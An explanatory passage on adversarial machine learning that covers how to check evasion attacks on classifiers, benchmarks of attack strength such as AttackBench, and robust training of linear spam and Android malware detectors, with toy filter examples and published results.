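### Checking the attack

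When few inputs evade a classifier, the tester has to find out whether the classifier is strong or the attack is weak. Four checks catch many weak attacks.

With an unlimited budget, every input should evade the classifier, because the attacker could replace it with a legitimate one. A curve that levels off below 100% suggests that the search is getting stuck, but other constraints on the attacker can have the same effect. For example, a spammer who can only add words can't get "prize, click" past the toy filter at any budget. The tester should lift such constraints for this check. If the score is linear, the tester can instead calculate where the curve should level off by moving every feature to the allowed value that lowers the score most.

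Once the search has finished, adding steps shouldn't raise the false negative rate. If doubling the number of steps does raise it, the original search stopped too early, and the tester should keep increasing the number until the rate settles.

An attack that uses a surrogate or only sends queries shouldn't beat a direct attack, because an attacker who has the target's weights could run those attacks too. RobustBench, a public ranking of image classifiers, flags a result as possibly flawed if a query-only attack does more damage than the gradient attacks.

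Finally, the search should reproduce the exact answer on a linear classifier. For "prize, click" and a budget of three words, the code should return a score of −3. This checks the attack code, not the classifier being tested, and would catch code that uses the misprinted stopping rule from the 2013 paper.

### Seven published defences, attacked again

Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, turned checks like these into software. They list six faults and give each an automatic warning sign:

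| Fault | Warning sign | Repair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No usable gradient | the gradient is zero, or computing it produces an error | bypass the faulty component when computing the gradient |
| Noisy gradient | the loss changes by at least 10% on average at 100 random points very close to the input | average the loss over many random changes |
| Wrong result returned | the attack succeeds partway but returns a later input that fails | keep the best input found |
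| Unfinished search | the last 10 steps account for at least 1% of the total fall in the loss | use more steps or a different step size |
| Wrong target | the altered input fools the surrogate but not the real classifier | attack the complete defence |
| Stuck search | an attack with no budget limit fails | change the loss |

(The loss here is the quantity that the attack minimises, so it falls as the attack makes progress.)

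Returning the wrong result is a simple programming mistake, but the group found it in the projected gradient descent code of the four most widely used attack libraries.

They then repeated the original tests of seven defences, most of which other researchers had already shown to be weaker than claimed. Each test used 100 images. The table gives the robust accuracy before and after the repairs:

| Defence | Original test | After repair | Main faults |
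| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Defensive distillation | 95% | 1% | no usable gradient |
| k-winners-take-all | 67% | 9% | noisy gradient, wrong result returned, unfinished search |
| Random input transformations | 32% | 0% | noisy gradient, wrong result returned, unfinished search |
| Diverse ensemble | 48% | 0% | unfinished search, with only 10 steps |
| Detector based on several checks | 77% | 1% | unfinished search, very small gradients |
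| JPEG compression | 74% | 1% | attack aimed at a copy without the compression |
| Deep neural rejection | 75% | 3% | unfinished search, search stuck in the "reject" class |

Defensive distillation has much the same problem as the 2013 PDF networks. It trains a network to produce extreme outputs, which makes the gradient useless. Attacking the values the network computes before squashing them was enough to lower its robust accuracy from 95% to 1%.

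For comparison, the group tested an ordinary network, which had a robust accuracy of 0%, and one trained to resist attacks, which had 48%. None of the six signs appeared in either test, which suggests that they don't appear just because a classifier is hard to fool.

Even a good automatic attack can mislead if it uses the wrong loss. The group ran APGD with two different losses. Against defensive distillation, the first loss left a robust accuracy of 99% and the second left 0%. Against the detector, the first left 3% and the second left 68%. A tester who had used only one of the losses would have greatly overestimated the robustness of one of these classifiers.

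Pintor and colleagues compare their method to software testing, which can find known kinds of bugs but can't show that a program has none. Likewise, a stronger attack may still succeed even if no warning sign appears.

### How far common attacks fall short

A tester can compare an attack on a linear score with the exact solution. The exact solution is usually unknown for a neural network, so benchmarks compare each attack with the best result that any attack has found.

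Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, did this for the 102 attacks mentioned earlier, which are implementations of 20 methods. They ran the attacks on five CIFAR-10 networks, and some of them on four networks for ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs. Each attack could use up to 2,000 queries per image. A query is either a forward pass through the network, which computes the scores, or a backward pass, which computes the gradient, so the limit allows about 1,000 gradient steps.

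For each image, the benchmark takes the smallest successful change found by any attack. Together these changes give a best-known curve of robust accuracy, which reaches zero at some budget ε₀. An attack's "optimality" is

(ρ·ε₀ − area under the attack's curve) / (ρ·ε₀ − area under the best-known curve)

where ρ is the accuracy without an attack, and both areas stop at ε₀. An attack that matches the best-known curve scores 100%, and one that never succeeds within ε₀ scores 0%.

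Suppose a network classifies four images correctly, and the smallest known changes that fool it are 1, 2, 3 and 4 units long. An attack finds changes of 2, 2 and 4 units for the first three images and none for the last. The best-known area is the average of the smallest known distances, 2.5. The attack's area is (2 + 2 + 4 + 4)/4 = 3, where the failure counts as the limit of 4. The attack's optimality is (4 − 3)/(4 − 2.5), or about 67%.

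These are some of the averages over the five CIFAR-10 networks:

| Norm | Best attack | Optimality | Weaker results |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ℓ0 | σ-zero | 98.4% | PDPGD, 39.3% |
| ℓ1 | PDPGD | 93.2% | APGD from the ART library, 25.6% |
| ℓ2 | DDN | 92.9% | DeepFool, 32.3% or 40.6% depending on the library |
| ℓ∞ | APGD aimed at several wrong classes in turn | 97.6% | gradient sign step, 62.9%; DeepFool, 46.8% |

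Even the best single attack under ℓ1 or ℓ2 fell about 7% short of the best-known result. PDPGD came first under one norm and did poorly under another, so a tester can't choose an attack by its general reputation. Implementations of the same attack can also perform differently. The original code for ℓ1 APGD scored 90.9%, compared with 25.6% for the ART library's version. By default, ART restarts the attack five times instead of running it once, which used up the queries before the attack could try smaller budgets.

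A reimplementation sometimes outperforms the original code. On ImageNet under ℓ2, the original APGD scored 36.2% and another library's version scored 95.9%, apparently because the two used different losses. Cinà and colleagues advise testers to check an implementation before trusting it, and the four checks above are an easy way to start.

The benchmark also records how often each attack succeeds with no limit on the size of the change. An attack should always succeed under this condition, but one from the Foolbox library succeeded only 38% to 43% of the time on CIFAR-10, depending on the norm. Its robustness curves would have levelled off far above zero, which a tester who looked only at small budgets might have missed.

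In 2026, Scionis and colleagues extended this work from single attacks to combinations. They mainly compared their combinations with AutoAttack, the fixed set of four attacks used for the RobustBench rankings. They chose the combinations using 17 of the 30 networks and tested them on the other 13, with up to 12,000 queries per image.

On those 13 networks, AutoAttack's optimality ranged from 93.7% to almost 100%. The new combinations averaged 98.9% under ℓ1 and 99.6% under both ℓ2 and ℓ∞. AutoAttack tests only one budget at a time, so the group ran it at ten budgets and joined the results with straight lines, which makes its scores approximate.

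The difference can also matter at a single budget. For one ImageNet network under ℓ2, robust accuracy was 20.3% against AutoAttack and 15.5% against the new combination. Under ℓ∞, where AutoAttack has been used most, it was slightly stronger at its standard budgets on 8 of the 13 networks, by an average of 0.2 percentage points over all 13. AutoAttack still seems a sound choice for that norm and those budgets.

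All of these scores depend on the attacks in the pool, and a better attack could lower them substantially. Pintor and colleagues measured a robust accuracy of 90% against APGD for a network by Stutz and colleagues, but the "stuck search" sign appeared for all ten images they checked. In the 2026 tests, what appears to be the same network had a robust accuracy of 0% at the same ℓ∞ budget, against both AutoAttack and the new combinations.

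Scionis and colleagues also propose a way to rank classifiers without choosing a budget. They divide the area under a classifier's robust accuracy curve by the area for an imaginary classifier that has the largest crossing distance found for each input. For filters A and B, the imaginary filter has distances of 3, 3, 6 and 6, so its area is their average, 4.5. Filter A scores 3.5/4.5, or 78%, and filter B scores 3/4.5, or 67%.

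So A ranks first, and the score has the same weakness as the average distance. The group says testers should also look at the part of the curve that matters for their use. They should look at more than one norm too, because the network that ranked first of 20 under ℓ∞ ranked 13th, 14th and 16th under ℓ0, ℓ1 and ℓ2.

Another idea from the same work can save computation. More queries can only reveal smaller successful changes, so a classifier's robust accuracy curve can only move down as the test continues. If a new classifier's curve after 4,000 queries already lies below an established classifier's curve after 12,000, the tester can reject the new one without finishing the test. But if the attacks on the established classifier failed for one of the reasons above, its curve is too high, and the tester may reject the better classifier.

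Every attack in the 2026 pool uses gradients, so a classifier that hides its gradients could defeat them all. Each attack would still score close to 100%, because the best-known result it is compared with would be just as poor. The group acknowledges that its method can't fairly test such classifiers until someone adds attacks that don't use gradients.

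## Using the formulation to train a more robust linear classifier

A designer whose linear filter turns out to be easy to evade can retrain it with the attack in mind. To see what such training aims for, compare the toy filter with one that has weights (2, 2, −2, −2) and a constant of 1. Both give "prize, click" a score of 5, but the attacker's best changes lower the two scores at different rates:

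| Words changed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weights (4, 2, −2, −1), b = −1 | 5 | 1 | −1 | −3 | −4 |
| Weights (2, 2, −2, −2), b = 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 | −1 | −3 |

Evasion takes two changes against the first filter and three against the second, but the second filter produces more false positives. It blocks an empty message, which scores 1, and it also blocks "click, meeting", which the first filter accepted.

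The new constant causes both errors. With the new weights and the old constant of −1, the filter would accept both messages, but "prize, click" would score only 3 and two changes would again be enough to evade the filter. No choice of weights can prevent this if the filter accepts empty messages, because deleting "prize" and "click" takes two changes and leaves an empty message.

### Putting the attack inside training

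Let y be 1 for a malicious training example and −1 for a legitimate one. The product y·g(x), the example's margin, is positive when the classifier gets the example right. A linear SVM uses the hinge loss,

max(0, 1 − y·g(x))

which is zero once the margin reaches 1 and rises by one for each unit of margin below that. Worst-case training lets an attacker move each example by up to d before the learner counts the loss:

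minimise over w and b: Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢ·g(xᵢ + δᵢ)), with each δᵢ chosen to make its term as large as possible, subject to ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ d

For most classifiers, someone would have to run an attack on every example each time the weights changed. A linear score makes this unnecessary. The hinge loss never falls as the margin shrinks, so the attacker's best move is the one that reduces the margin most, and that reduction is d·‖w‖\*, the budget times the dual norm. The problem becomes

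minimise over w and b: Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢ·g(xᵢ) + d·‖w‖\*)

This is ordinary training with every margin reduced by the same amount, and it is still convex, so standard software can solve it. Suppose the toy features can take any real value and the attacker has an ℓ1 budget of 1.5. The first filter's largest absolute weight is 4, so the margin of "prize, click" falls by 1.5 × 4 = 6, from 5 to −1, and its loss is 2. With the second filter, the margin falls only to 2 and the loss stays at zero. The same substitution works for logistic regression, because its loss also depends only on the margin and rises as the margin falls.

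Evasion attackers don't alter legitimate mail. If only malicious examples move, the learner minimises

Σ over malicious examples: max(0, 1 − g(xᵢ) + d·‖w‖\*) + Σ over legitimate examples: max(0, 1 + g(xᵢ))

Now write the constant as b = b′ + (d/2)·‖w‖\*. Both sums then contain the same extra term, (d/2)·‖w‖\*, just as if the attacker could move examples of both classes by d/2. So attacking only the malicious class gives the weights that a two-sided attack with half the budget would give, plus a higher constant. (This assumes that training doesn't penalise the constant.)

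The higher constant blocks more legitimate mail. If an operator then resets the threshold to keep false positives at 1%, the reset cancels the higher constant, and only the change in the weights remains as a defence. This is a good reason to compare ordinary and robust filters at the same false positive rate.

### What regularisation already does

Ordinary SVM training adds a penalty on the size of the weights (regularisation) to stop the classifier from fitting chance patterns in the training data. The penalty resembles the term d·‖w‖\*, but it sits outside the individual losses. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008) proved in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines* that this penalty is exactly equivalent to a particular kind of worst-case attack.

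Their result requires that no hyperplane separates the two classes in the training data. The attacker may move any of the examples, but the lengths of all the moves together can't exceed c. Then, for every w and b, the largest total hinge loss that the attacker can cause is

c·‖w‖\* + Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢ·g(xᵢ))

so minimising the worst case and minimising the penalised loss are the same problem. The usual SVM squares the norm, which only changes the value of c that gives a particular solution.

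The proof uses the fact that the classes overlap, so every linear classifier gets at least one training example wrong. The attacker uses the whole budget on that example, where each unit of lost margin adds a full unit of loss, and so adds c·‖w‖\* to the loss. Splitting the budget across examples can't add more, because no example's loss rises faster than its margin falls. Suppose the toy filter's training data include the colleague's legitimate "click, regards", which scores 0. An ℓ1 budget of 0.5 raises that score to 2 and the loss from 1 to 3. The same budget used on "prize, click" would reduce the margin from 5 to 3 and add no loss.

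The budget c in the theorem covers the whole training set. With 1,000 emails and c = 10, the attacker can move each email by only 0.01 on average, so the theorem doesn't show that a regularised SVM withstands a change of length 10 to every spam message. Xu and colleagues point out that giving each of n examples its own budget of c could make the penalty up to n times as large, which they consider too conservative. That seems right for random noise, which is unlikely to affect every example in the worst possible way at once, but it is less convincing for spam, because a spammer can disguise every message.

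When each example has its own evasion budget, the effect on the loss can still be compared with a penalty. If k of the n examples have margins of 1 or less before the attack, a budget of d for each example adds between k·d·‖w‖\* and n·d·‖w‖\* to the loss. Reducing ‖w‖\* lowers both bounds, so the choice of norm matters in both kinds of training.

### Which weights suit which attacker

An ℓ1 attack makes a few large changes where the weights are largest, so the learner should keep the largest weight small by spreading the evidence evenly over many features. An ℓ∞ attack makes many small changes, so the learner should keep the sum of the absolute weights small. Penalising that sum tends to set many weights to zero. The ordinary ℓ2 penalty suits an ℓ2 attacker.

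Adding a filter that looks only at "prize", with weights (6, 0, 0, 0) and b = −1, shows the conflict. All three filters below give "prize, click" a score of 5, and the table lists their crossing distances when features can take any real value:

| Weights | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (4, 2, −2, −1) | 1.25 | 1 | 0.56 |
| (2, 2, −2, −2) | 2.5 | 1.25 | 0.63 |
| (6, 0, 0, 0) | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

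The filter with evenly spread weights is the hardest to evade with a few large changes, while the filter that relies on one word is the hardest to evade with many small changes.

Even weights are right only if every change costs the attacker the same. Otherwise the attacker exploits the largest ratio of weight to cost, as in Lowd and Meek's study, so the weights should be proportional to the costs. For the spammer whose cost is 3 for changing "prize" and 1 for changing any other word, evading the original filter cost 4. Against the even filter, she deletes "click" and adds "meeting" and "regards", which lowers the score to −1 at a cost of only 3, and her message still contains "prize". A spammer who had to keep "prize" couldn't evade the original filter at all, but she can evade the even filter with these same changes because it gives "prize" less weight.

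### Training for deleted features

When features have limits, an attack no longer reduces every margin by the same amount. Globerson and Roweis (2006), in *Nightmare at Test Time*, studied an adversary who can zero up to K features of each example, choosing different features for each one. The attack reduces an example's margin by the sum of its K largest values of yᵢ·wⱼ·xᵢⱼ. In the original toy filter with K = 1, the margin falls by 4 for "prize, click" and by 2 for "click" alone.

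That leaves a small maximisation inside the training problem for every example. Globerson and Roweis replaced each one with a minimisation that has the same value, using a price z per deletion:

minimise over z: K·z + Σⱼ max(0, yᵢ·wⱼ·xᵢⱼ − z)

For "prize, click" with K = 1, setting the dual variable to 2 gives 2 + (4 − 2) = 4, which is correct. The learner can now choose the weights and the dual variables together by solving a quadratic program, a standard type of convex problem. The program needs roughly one variable for each feature of each example, so in 2006 it was practical for about a thousand examples with a thousand features.

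They compared the method with a linear SVM on twelve pairs of handwritten digits that are easy to confuse. They trained each classifier on 50 images per digit, then removed up to 150 of the 784 pixels at test time. Over 20 repetitions, error rose more slowly for the robust classifier as more pixels were removed. For fours and sevens with 50 missing pixels, increasing K, the number of deletions the classifier was trained to withstand, helped up to K = 25.

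The spam tests used 50 training emails and deleted up to 50 features. On a public collection with 57 features, the robust filter beat the SVM even when no features were deleted. On one author's email, with 185 features, it beat the SVM for up to 20 deletions. Beyond that, neither filter did better than giving every email the more common label.

These results are weaker evidence of robustness to attackers than the method's design suggests, because the deletions in the digit tests, and apparently in the spam tests, were random. Globerson and Roweis also chose K using separate data with the same number of deletions as the test, a number a defender wouldn't know in advance. With so few training examples, part of the gain may come from less overfitting.

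### Even weights in practice

Kolcz and Teo (2009), in *Feature weighting for improved classifier robustness*, had already recommended more even weights for spam filters, on heuristic grounds. *Multiple classifier systems under attack* (2010) investigated the related idea of training many classifiers on random subsets of the data and features so that no feature becomes too important. Averaging the outputs of linear classifiers is the same as averaging their weights, so the result is still a single linear filter.

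Demontis, Russu and colleagues (2017), in *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings*, used the theorem of Xu and colleagues to explain when even weights should help, and tested the prediction. They measured evenness as

E = ‖w‖₁ / (n·‖w‖∞)

where n is the number of features. E is 1 when all the absolute weights are equal and 1/n when only one weight is non-zero. The original toy filter has an evenness of 9/16, or about 0.56, and the even one has 1.

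The group trained SVMs with five different penalties on 500 emails or PDF files, attacked the malicious half of another 500, and averaged the results over five random splits. The spam filters recorded which of 200 words appeared in each email, and the attacker could add or remove any of them. The PDF detectors counted 114 keywords, which the attacker could only add. In both tests the SVM with an ℓ∞ penalty, which limits the largest weight, degraded most slowly as the attacker changed more features.

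But a filter with even weights has to store and evaluate nearly all of them, which is a drawback on a phone. Demontis and colleagues therefore proposed a mixture, (1 − ρ)·‖w‖₁ + ρ·‖w‖∞, which sets many weights to zero while still limiting the largest. The resulting classifier was reasonably secure with far fewer non-zero weights. On the PDF data it was more secure than the standard SVM despite a lower E, because E counts every weight, while an attacker who can only add keywords exploits only the negative ones. The same problem appears in the toy filters, where a spammer who can only add words lowers the score to 2 on the original filter and to 1 on the "more robust" one. Neither score is low enough to get the message through.

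The largest test used Android malware. In *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!*, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2017) modified DREBIN, a linear SVM that classifies apps by the permissions, function calls and web addresses they contain. Their version, Sec-SVM, keeps the usual hinge loss and ℓ2 penalty but puts a lower and an upper limit on every weight. They chose the limits that gave the highest sum of the detection rate without an attack and one hundredth of the average detection rate under simulated attacks.

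The data came from 121,329 harmless apps and 5,615 malicious ones. Each of ten runs trained on 30,000 apps with 10,000 features, and the threshold blocked 1% of harmless apps. Without an attack, the averaging method detected over 96% of malware, and the standard SVM and Sec-SVM detected slightly less. An attacker with perfect knowledge then needed only two feature changes to bring the standard SVM's detection rate down to 60%. Against Sec-SVM, the same drop took fifteen. (The paper calls this about ten times as many, but it is 7.5.)

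The weights explain much of the difference. The largest absolute weight averaged 2.5 for the standard SVM, about 1 for the averaging method and 0.5 for Sec-SVM, so a single change could lower Sec-SVM's score by only a fifth as much as the standard SVM's. Sec-SVM also gave larger weights to signs of malware than to signs of harmless apps, so the best attacks on it mostly removed features, which is harder to do without breaking an app than adding them.

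### Choosing features with evasion in mind

Designers can apply the same trade-off to feature selection by scoring each candidate set on its accuracy plus λ times its average crossing distance. Suppose one vocabulary gives a filter 97% accuracy and an average crossing distance of two words, and another gives 96% and four words. With λ = 0.01 per word, the totals are 0.99 and 1.00, so the designer picks the second. With λ = 0.001, she picks the first. The choice of λ depends on how likely attacks are and how much ordinary accuracy the operator is willing to lose, and can't be determined from the data alone.

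A simpler rule is to keep only features that attackers can't remove. The Android study tested this with a version of Sec-SVM that used only the app's manifest, whose entries an attacker generally can't delete without breaking the app. It detected significantly less malware than the other classifiers even without an attack, and attackers could still add misleading entries. Ordinary feature selection, by contrast, favours the most informative features, which Globerson and Roweis found also tend to be the ones a worst-case adversary deletes.

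### When attackers adapt

Attackers adapt to new filters, and worst-case training accounts for some of that adaptation. The aware filter of Dalvi and colleagues relied on the spammer not knowing that it had changed. Worst-case training instead assumes that the attacker knows the new weights and makes the best response the budget allows, so it already covers the case where the weights are public.

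Training this way protects the classifier only against the kinds of changes included in the training problem. Pierazzi and colleagues evaded Sec-SVM, the hardened version of DREBIN, with transplanted code, which can add many features at once. Demontis and colleagues had themselves conceded that enough changes can make a malicious app's features almost identical to a harmless app's, and that no learning algorithm can then tell them apart. They attribute this to the choice of features and suggest frequent retraining on varied data, which would at least make the current weights harder for an attacker to learn.

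Recent work on malware has found the same limit for retraining on attacked examples. In *REPLICANT*, McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) trained a program to choose which pieces of harmless code to add to an Android app, using only the detector's verdicts as feedback. It evaded seven detectors, including Sec-SVM, with an average success rate of 78.8%. Retraining against a version of the attack with full access to the detector cut the success rates of both that version and an older attack to below 17%. But a detector retrained on the older attack alone was over five times as vulnerable to the new one. Retraining against the new attack also became less effective when attackers gained pieces of code that the defender hadn't used.
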